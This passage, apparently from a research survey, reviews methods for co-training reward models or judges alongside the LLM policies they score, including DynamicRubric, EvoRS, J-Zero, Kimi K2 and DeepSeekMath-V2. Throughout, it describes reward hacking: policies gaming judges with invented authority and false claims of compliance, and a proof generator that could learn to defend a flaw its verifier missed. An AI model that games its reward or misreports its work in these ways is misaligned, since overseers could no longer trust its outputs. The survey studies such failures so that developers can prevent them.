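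Mistral-7B-Instruct, a policy the reward model had never trained with, also reached a higher win rate with the updated reward model (46.8%) than with the original (42.0%), so the improvement was not just a closer fit to the Llama policy. In a rare test on current answers, GPT-4 compared the answers that the reward models picked from the latest Llama policy's output, and the updated models won more often after each update. But the same version of GPT-4 judged all these comparisons except RewardBench, so they would not reveal a preference that GPT-4 shared with the reward model.

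A longer run with four policy updates shows where the assumption fails.

| Policy update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the new policy's answer | 63.5% | 67.3% | 65.1% | 57.7% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 34.7% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 40.3% |

At the fourth update, the reward model still preferred the new policy, but the policy's win rate with GPT-4 as judge had fallen by 4.6 points. Training the reward model on that policy's answers would have taught it to prefer a policy that GPT-4 rated worse than the previous one. The 60% rule would have stopped the run in time, but one run is weak evidence that the same threshold will work elsewhere.

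Shi and colleagues also prove that the alternating steps never lower the expected reward, but the proof assumes that the labels are unbiased, which is in doubt. The expected reward is also the reward model's own score, so it would rise if the model added a point to every answer. Mutual-Taught has nothing comparable to the gold model that defined quality in the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

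### DynamicRubric

DynamicRubric divides the judge's work between two models. A generator reads the prompt and the policy's eight answers, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A verifier checks every answer against every criterion, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

$$E(y) = \frac{\sum_m w_m v_m(y)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$, and $v_m(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise. In each round, the generator trains on the current policy's answers, then the policy trains on the new scores. The generator and the policy start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The verifier, another Qwen3 model, stays fixed.

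A ten-option test question about the angular momentum of a hurricane shows how training can sharpen the criteria. The untrained generator's criteria were whether an answer showed its steps, used the right formula, stayed on topic and gave its chosen letter in the required format. Two answers met all of these and tied at 15 points, although one assumed an unrealistically fast rotation. After two rounds of training, the criteria included whether an answer worked out the rotation from wind speed and radius. The better answer then scored 53 points and the other 24.

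### Why separation gives no direction

The generator's first training reward requires no labels. If $p_m$ is the share of the policy's answers that meet criterion $m$, the reward for separating them is

$$R_{\text{sep}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p_m(1-p_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A criterion that every answer meets earns nothing, and one that half the answers meet earns the maximum of 0.25. But a criterion and its opposite always earn the same amount. If three of four answers give a source for their main claim, "gives a source" earns 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and "gives no source" earns 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875. When the first criterion is used alone, GRPO gives the three sourced answers signals of +0.58 each and the other answer −1.73. Using the second instead reverses every sign, so the policy learns to leave out its sources.

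Ranked reference answers supply the missing direction. They come from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers to each prompt, which GPT-4 ranked. The generator writes its criteria after reading only the policy's answers, and the verifier applies those criteria to the reference answers. If $S_i$ is the score of the answer ranked $i$-th, the generator's second reward is

$$R_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \sigma(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

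Each term is negative and moves closer to zero as the better answer's lead grows. The denominator gives the most weight to the top of the ranking and to neighbouring answers. If there are only two reference answers and only the better one gives a source, "gives a source" scores $\log\sigma(1)$, or −0.31, and its opposite scores $\log\sigma(-1)$, or −1.31, so the generator learns to use "gives a source".

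This works only for qualities on which the reference answers differ. If both answers give a source, the two criteria receive the same −0.69 and the ranking doesn't favour either. The reference answers also stay the same while the policy changes, so they may contain no examples of its new habits. If the policy started ending half its answers with an overconfident summary, a criterion that favours the summary would receive the full separation reward, and reference answers without such summaries could not correct this error. The paper's proof that its two rewards together widen score gaps in the right direction assumes that the reference rankings keep such errors under control.

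Leaving out the ranked answers did less harm than this argument suggests. Average accuracy on six tests of judging was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the separation reward. This is probably because the generator's instructions require every criterion to be phrased so that "yes" means good. Qwen3 can then set the direction using its own standard of quality, which is often right but which the policy shares. The generator is also instructed to avoid criteria that need outside facts to check, so the criteria are unlikely to expose a false claim that both models treat as true.

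### Updated and stale generators, and the test in WeChat

To test whether updates help the policy, the researchers continued training it from the end of its first round, once with the old generator and once with a generator updated on the policy's latest answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four tests of open-ended answers. It had also received more training, which could explain part of its advantage. But the same extra training on the original policy's answers could make a generator less accurate, so the newer answers probably mattered too. The experiment covered only two rounds.

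Judges from outside the Qwen family confirmed the overall gains. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.5% to 67.1%. Another policy, trained on criteria written by a much larger Qwen3 model that had not seen the answers, reached 58.5%. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the two trained policies had win rates of 67.1% and 54.1%, respectively. The DynamicRubric policies also improved on mathematics, science and programming questions with known answers, so they had not merely learned a style that judges like.

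Tencent also used the method on an 80-billion-parameter model for the AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous production model, people searched more, stayed longer and gave more positive signals. The differences were statistically significant, though the company withheld their sizes. The new model now serves all users. This evidence comes from users rather than a Qwen model, but it measures engagement, not accuracy. The comparison also did not include the same model trained with a stale generator, so it is stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for updating the generator.

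### EvoRS

New criteria may not be enough if the scoring method is at fault. Li and colleagues tested several methods on 20 answers that used tricks such as invented authority to look professional. The answers averaged 0.71 from a scorer of general quality, 0.96 from a checklist and 0.42 from a method that deducted points for flaws. EvoRS can therefore change the criteria, the scoring method or the way the scores combine.

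The policy was Qwen3-4B. Qwen3.5-27B, a later and larger model from the same developer, scored its answers and was never trained during the process. Every five training steps, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 examined recent answers and their scores, looked for a failure, and proposed several repairs. Software then scored the same recent answers with the current reward system and with each proposed version. It adopted a repair only if the new version corrected the failure without penalizing good answers or erasing useful differences between scores.

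In one run on writing tasks, the agent found answers that scored well despite leftover placeholders and word-count tags. It added a penalty factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the main score. Later it proposed a stricter penalty for text that mixed writing systems, but the system rejected this change because it also penalized clean technical writing in the test on recent answers.

The next table compares EvoRS with other reward systems that used the same scorer. Quality is the average score out of 100 from three judges outside the Qwen family. Shortcuts are tricks that raise scores without improving the work. The table reports them as a share of answers in writing and of conversational turns in roleplay.

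| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing shortcuts | Roleplay quality | Roleplay shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| Final EvoRS system, used from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 | 7.2% |

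The last row is the best evidence for changing the judge during training. If EvoRS had succeeded only by finding a better reward system, using that system from the first step should have worked at least as well. In roleplay it did much worse. In writing it led to slightly lower quality but fewer shortcuts, so the evidence there is weaker. EvoRS's lead over fixed criteria is also small in writing, where it won on 502 of 994 prompts and lost on 463. In roleplay it won 145 of 194 comparisons.

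To count shortcuts fairly, Li and colleagues defined the shortcut categories from the untrained policy's answers, froze them before comparing methods, and withheld them from the agent that designed the repairs. Three language models from different developers later rechecked some of the roleplay results and ranked the methods in the same order. People also labelled 60 answers, and their labels matched one of these models' 90% of the time and another's 88%.

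For writing, however, the categories may not have been entirely hidden from the agent. They were invented authority, claims to have met the instructions, and excessive focus on one scoring dimension, and the agent's published guidance lists almost the same three shortcuts. Li and colleagues say that the agent's diagnoses came from the training answers, so it may have found these patterns by itself. But the overlap makes the writing audit a weaker test of whether EvoRS can prevent failures that nobody told it to look for.

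They also checked whether the rewards ranked the current policy's answers correctly, which is close to the measurement needed to detect growing shared error. At several points in training, three language models ranked the answers within groups of four, 480 groups in all, without seeing the rewards. At most checkpoints, the EvoRS rewards agreed with these rankings more often than the other methods' rewards did. One of the three models, GPT-5.4, had also designed the repairs, so its rankings were not fully independent. People checked 20 of the groups and agreed with the models' combined ranking on 71% of pairs.

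## Outside evidence and slower updates as ways to keep the judge reliable

The ranked reference answers in DynamicRubric and the preference data in URPO gave the judge outside evidence, but researchers assembled both before training began. Other systems try to give the judge reliable labels for the policy's latest answers. Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to update the judge less often so that it has less chance to drift along with the policy.

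### Labels based on an answer's origin

*J-Zero* builds on the idea that how a model produced two answers can show which is likely to be better, so nobody has to read them to label the pair. In each round, its challenger trains for 5 steps to write harder tasks, its solver trains for 15 steps to answer them, and its judge, a reward model, trains for 8 steps. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score poorly and a lower one when a task nearly copies its other tasks. The solver trains on the tasks where the judge's scores for its answers vary most.

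The judge learns from two kinds of preference pair. For a role pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the label marks the solver's answer as better because the solver has practised answering, while the challenger has only practised asking. For a subtask pair, the challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The label marks the combined answer as better than the solver's single-attempt answer to the whole task. For a task to plan a family's week in Paris, the subtasks covered transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and layout.

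Role pairs include answers that are worse than the solver's usual work. Subtask pairs include answers that should be better than the solver can yet write in a single attempt, and the judge has to recognize such answers for the solver to learn to write them. The judge trains on equal numbers of each, with the same loss as the reward model in Mutual-Taught. But that reward model restarted from its original weights at each update, while the judge in J-Zero continues from the previous round's weights, so errors can carry over.

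None of these labels depends on the judge's current scores, but the judge can still affect them through the solver, which is trained to raise those scores. If the solver learns to pad its answers because the judge rewards padding, the role pairs strengthen the judge's preference for padding, as the pairs in Mutual-Taught can. Subtask pairs are less prone to this because the same solver writes the material for both answers, but an answer combined from five parts could easily be longer than one written in a single attempt.

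### How often the labels are right

The researchers checked the labels in every round by asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. They showed it each pair in both orders and dropped pairs without a consistent winner. In the first round, Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the role labels but only 21.1% of the subtask labels. Agreement with the role labels then fell to about 66%, while agreement with the subtask labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

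The researchers attribute the decline to the tasks becoming harder, so that both the solver and the challenger struggle to answer them. The rise also makes sense, because splitting up a task helps only once the solver can handle the parts.

A short calculation shows how much the judge could learn from these labels. If it currently gives both answers in a pair the same score, each label pushes the scores apart with equal force, whether the label is right or wrong. When a share $q$ of the labels is right, the average push toward the better answer is therefore proportional to

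$$2q - 1$$

In the first round, the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong labels was 0.76 for role pairs and −0.58 for subtask pairs, an average of 0.09. In later rounds, 66% of role labels and 70% to 80% of subtask labels were right, so the average was between 0.36 and 0.46. The judge therefore received four or five times as much useful signal per pair late in training as at the start.

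The paper argues that the judge always has a usable signal, because one kind of pair is reliable when the other is not. But labels that are wrong four times out of five are worse than no labels. Leaving out the subtask pairs for the first three rounds might have worked better. The check also depends on Claude's judgment and covers only the pairs where Claude was consistent. The labels on the remaining pairs are probably closer to random.

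### What the updated judge added

The table shows average scores when the challenger and the solver both start from Qwen3-4B-Base. Checkable tasks include mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. Open tasks include writing and advice.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge updated on role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
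| Judge updated on subtask pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge updated on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With the updated judge, scores rose in all ten rounds. Two earlier systems that also train without outside tasks got worse after the second round. One of them, R-Zero, rewards agreement with the majority answer, so its early peak resembles the rise and fall that Shafayat and colleagues saw with majority voting.

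Training with the fixed judge went about as well as with the updated one for three rounds, then stopped making progress. Final scores with the fixed judge were 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open ones. The timing fits the label check, because the updated judge began to do better at about the time most of the subtask labels became correct.

The size of the benefit is less certain. With a smaller judge of 3 billion parameters, updating added 0.56 points on checkable tasks and 2.75 on open ones. When both judges stayed fixed, the policy trained with the smaller judge scored 19.58 on open tasks, compared with 16.37 for the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge. There is no obvious reason for a smaller judge to produce a policy that scores 3.2 points higher, so chance variation between runs may explain part of the 4.44-point gain. The experiment also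 did not include a judge updated the same number of times on old answers, so it does not show whether the answers had to be recent.

RM-Bench includes pairs in which the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. The judge's accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while its accuracy on pairs where the better answer was also more elaborate fell by 0.74 points. The judge therefore did not simply learn to prefer elaborate answers, which the subtask pairs might have led it to do.

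J-Zero's judge and policy came from different model families and had no pretraining in common, which is the main limitation for the question of shared errors. The policies were Qwen3 models, and the judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers had trained it on preferences that people and AI models curated together, so J-Zero started with a great deal of outside judgment even though it uses no outside data during self-training. The result is good evidence that updating a judge can help, but it does not settle whether updating helps when both models begin with the same mistakes.

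The researchers ran one experiment within a single family, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as challenger and solver with the same Llama-based judge. Scores rose by only 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open ones. The shared family may not explain these small gains, since R-Zero also gained little with that policy (0.78 and 0.08 points). The researchers did not try a fixed judge with the Llama policy, so the effect of updating the judge is unknown in that setting. A proper test would compare two equally accurate judges, one built on the policy's base model and one on a different base, with each run both fixed and updated.

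### A critic that practises on checkable tasks

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained with a judge and policy from the same base model. For open-ended prompts such as creative writing, the model writes several answers, then judges them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and relevance. Others forbid tricks that tend to please judges, including praising the user's question and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

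Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic using the policy's latest answers to problems that software can check. If the policy confidently gives a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the answer key reveals the error even if the critic would have accepted it. Unlike the labels in J-Zero, the answer key remains correct no matter how much the critic has shaped the policy.

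Moonshot hoped that practice on checkable problems would also make the critic better at judging answers that no program can check. This is plausible for skills that both kinds of task need, such as noticing that a conclusion does not follow. It is less plausible for matters of taste, or for facts that never appear in the checkable problems. Moonshot's published results cover the finished model and do not isolate the effect of updating the critic.

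The company described one bias that checkable tasks may not remove. The rubrics discourage hedging and reward a single clear answer, so the model may sound too certain when a question is ambiguous. Training against an answer key can penalize false confidence about a sum, but a question such as which career to choose has no answer key.

Moonshot put more of this evidence directly into the reward for the next model in the series. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the company applied judges on top of verified rewards in training for chat, coding, search and the creation of documents and other artifacts. The check establishes whether the work succeeded, and the judge adds finer distinctions, such as whether the level of detail is right. Moonshot also used several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks to make reward hacking harder. A policy that learns to exploit one rubric may fail on another,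 although one model applying several rubrics has the same gaps in its knowledge each time.

*Kimi K2.5* also describes a case of a judge from one generation scoring the next. Moonshot used Kimi K2 to check answers to synthetic visual puzzles during the training of K2.5. It had built K2.5 by further training a K2 checkpoint and had fine-tuned it partly on answers K2 wrote, so the judge and policy were related through both weights and data. The risk here is probably small, because puzzles leave less room for shared preferences than essays do.

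### Expert labels for mathematical proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the outside evidence has to come from people who can read it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems and used an existing DeepSeek model to write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, learned to write an analysis of each proof and then a score. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward for the score is

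$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also rated some of the analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate. The rise may partly overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier supplied the ratings in both training and testing. Still, the meta-verifier learned its standards from experts, whereas the meta-judge of Wu and colleagues learned from no outside evidence and became heavily biased.

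The researchers then trained a proof generator, the policy, using the verifier's scores as rewards. They had noticed that a generator often declared its own proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in it. Two models from the same base therefore don't have to miss the same errors, if one of them has trained on expert labels. To give the generator some of the verifier's skill, they made it assess each of its own proofs, with the reward

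$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

$s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that reports the failure and explains it well gets a reward of 0.24, while one that reports success gets 0.

This rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a flaw in a proof, so $s$ is 1. A generator that claims success can get the full reward of 1, while one that correctly reports a fatal flaw gets only 0.76. Training would then teach the generator to repeat the mistake and defend it.

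The danger is real because the two models share recent training as well as a base model. In each iteration, the generator starts from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines the skills of both models.

### What repeated checking can find

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and labelling them took the mathematicians longer. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analyses a proof many times, and whenever an analysis reports a problem, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the problem is real. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human labels entirely.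 The researchers report that its labels agreed well with those of experts, but they give no figure.

Repetition adds information because a verifier that misses a flaw on one attempt may find it on another. If it finds a flaw with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5% and 64 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt finds the flaw is 96%. With $p$ at 0.1%, it is only 6%, and with $p$ at zero, more attempts don't help. Repeated checking therefore works well for flaws that the verifier misses by chance and badly for those it almost never detects. A proof with the second kind of flaw gets a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on that label as if an expert had approved the proof.

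The final results are nevertheless encouraging. Mathematicians marked the system's best proofs for three competitions from 2024 and 2025. It fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, including five of six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam competition. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. The judge and the policy were the same model, yet its checks largely agreed with the mathematicians' marks, as one would expect if few shared errors had survived.

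But 24 problems are a small sample, and the experts saw only the best-rated proof for each. The paper doesn't report the share of wrong proofs that the verifier passed in each iteration, so a change in shared error could have gone unnoticed. Its comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems used DeepSeek's own verifier as the judge, so it is weaker evidence than the experts' marks.

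Formal proof assistants such as Lean can avoid this problem. A program checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and its verdict does not depend on any language model. However, the policy must write its proofs in that language, and most other kinds of answers have no comparable checker.

### Replaying earlier preferences

A model can also lose good standards that it once had. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, try to prevent this by mixing old preference data into self-rewarding training. Their method, DICE, starts with a model that has already gone through DPO, and uses the reward implied by its latest DPO training to label 16 new answers to each prompt:

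$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

The first term measures how much more likely the last round of training made the answer. The second penalizes the answer's length $|y|$, with $\alpha$ chosen so that preferred and rejected answers are about equally long. Without the penalty, preferred answers were 1,031 characters longer on average, and with it the difference was 21. The model then trains on a mixture of new pairs and pairs from its original DPO training.

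GPT-4 labeled the original dataset, UltraFeedback, although Chen and colleagues call the data human preferences. The replayed pairs are still outside evidence because another developer's model supplied the labels, but they do not tie the judge to human judgments.

The next table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that began at 12.7%.

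| Training pairs | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Half new, half replayed | 15.9% | 19.0% |

Once the length penalty was in place, replay made almost no difference in the first round. Over two rounds, an even mixture of old and new pairs gave the best result of the five proportions tested, at 20.7%. Training only on the old pairs reached 13.4% after one round and fell to 4.6% after two. With a Llama 3 model, DICE raised the win rate from 18.2% to 27.6%. But Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

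This limit is unsurprising, because the model has already learned from the replayed pairs. They can reinforce earlier standards, but they contain no information about mistakes that appear later in training.

DICE also provides some evidence against choosing a judge for independence alone. The researchers compared three judges on 500 pairs of answers from the current policy, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. The policy's own implied reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model with the same base and training data agreed 62.4% of the time, and an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. The judge closest to the policy did best by this measure. Agreement with GPT-4o may overstate the quality of a judge that learned from GPT-4's labels, although the separate reward model had the same advantage. The comparison also measures only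 overall agreement, not which errors each judge made.

### Slower updates in a toy experiment

All of these methods bring in evidence or preserve it. The speed of the judge's updates may matter too, and Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, tested this in a world small enough to measure completely. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which allows $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible outputs. Every output has a fixed true quality $q^*$ that the judge can't see. Because the list of outputs is so short, one can calculate the policy's expected quality exactly:

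$$Q = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,q^*(y)$$

The judge's alignment is the rank correlation between its scores and the true quality over all 4,096 outputs. It equals 1 if the judge ranks every output correctly and is about 0 if its scores are unrelated to quality. Before self-training, the judge learned to partly match the true quality. The table gives averages at the end of training.

| Condition | Policy's quality | Judge's alignment |
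|---|---|---|
| Judge updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Fixed judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average score of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Judge continually corrected with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

When both models changed together, quality rose once and then stopped improving, but the judge's scores for the policy kept climbing. The policy soon wrote nearly the same output every time, so it had little chance of finding anything better, and the judge learned from an ever narrower set of examples. Updating the judge a tenth as often slowed this narrowing and gave the policy more time to explore.

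The fixed judge had better alignment than the slowly updated one, 0.72 against 0.67, yet it led to a worse policy. Alignment over all possible outputs, like accuracy on a fixed test, does not show how well the judge ranks the few outputs that the policy currently produces. Updates without true labels also beat no updates, which is odd because they add no outside information about quality. They may have helped by changing how the policy searched.

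Part of the gain from slower updates may come from avoiding one bad run. One of the five ordinary runs got stuck at a much lower quality than the rest. According to Sarr, averaging several judges removed such failures without raising the best quality the policy could reach. If so, good ordinary runs ended at about 1.75, and roughly half of the improvement from 1.59 to 1.91 could come from avoiding failures. Sarr also tried updating the judge once per two, five or ten policy updates and reported the best result, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

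This is a personal blog post, and its experiment uses no language models or prompts. The policy and the judge are small networks with no shared pretrained base, so the results concern only the effect of the two changing together. The one-to-ten ratio is unlikely to carry over to language models, where a single update can be anything from one step to a whole round of training. It is more useful as a reason to try several update speeds before adding more judges.

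### What each remedy costs and which failure it addresses

Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on why the judge is going wrong. A judge that has fallen behind the policy needs fresh answers, while a drifting judge needs a stable standard. If the judge and the policy both learned a false claim in pretraining, only a source without that error can expose it.

| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
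|---|---|---|---|
| Labels based on an answer's origin | Extra answers from the models | A judge that has fallen behind the policy | Habits that the judge itself taught the policy |
| Practice on checkable tasks | Problems with answer keys or tests | Confident mistakes that the judge accepts | Qualities that no program can check |
| Expert labels | Specialists' time in every round | Errors inherited from the shared base | Errors that the experts also overlook |
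| Repeated checks by the same judge | Much more computing | Flaws that the judge overlooks by chance | Flaws that it almost never sees |
| Replay of earlier preferences | Very little, if the data already exist | Loss of earlier standards | Habits that appear later |
| Slower judge updates | A judge that is out of date for longer | Judge drift | Errors present from the start |
| Averaging several judges | Memory and computing for each judge | Quirks of a single judge | Errors that all the judges share |

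Averaging judges or pooling policies to produce rewards does little to correct errors that come from a shared base model. Slower updates and replay need few extra resources, so they are reasonable to try first, but they can only keep shared errors from growing. Removing errors that were present from the start requires answer keys, tests, experts, or at least a capable judge from another model family.

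Developers can also combine these remedies. In Sarr's experiment, adding some true labels to slow updates raised quality from 1.91 to 1.98, and Moonshot used rubrics, preference data and checkable problems together. Expert time is the scarcest resource, so it matters which answers experts review. DeepSeek's labelling process set aside proofs for possible expert review when its automatic checks were inconclusive. This is a sensible way to settle doubtful cases, but a proof passes if the judge fails to detect its mistake. Developers with a same-base judge should therefore spend part of their expert time on a random sample of the answers it approves with the most confidence.
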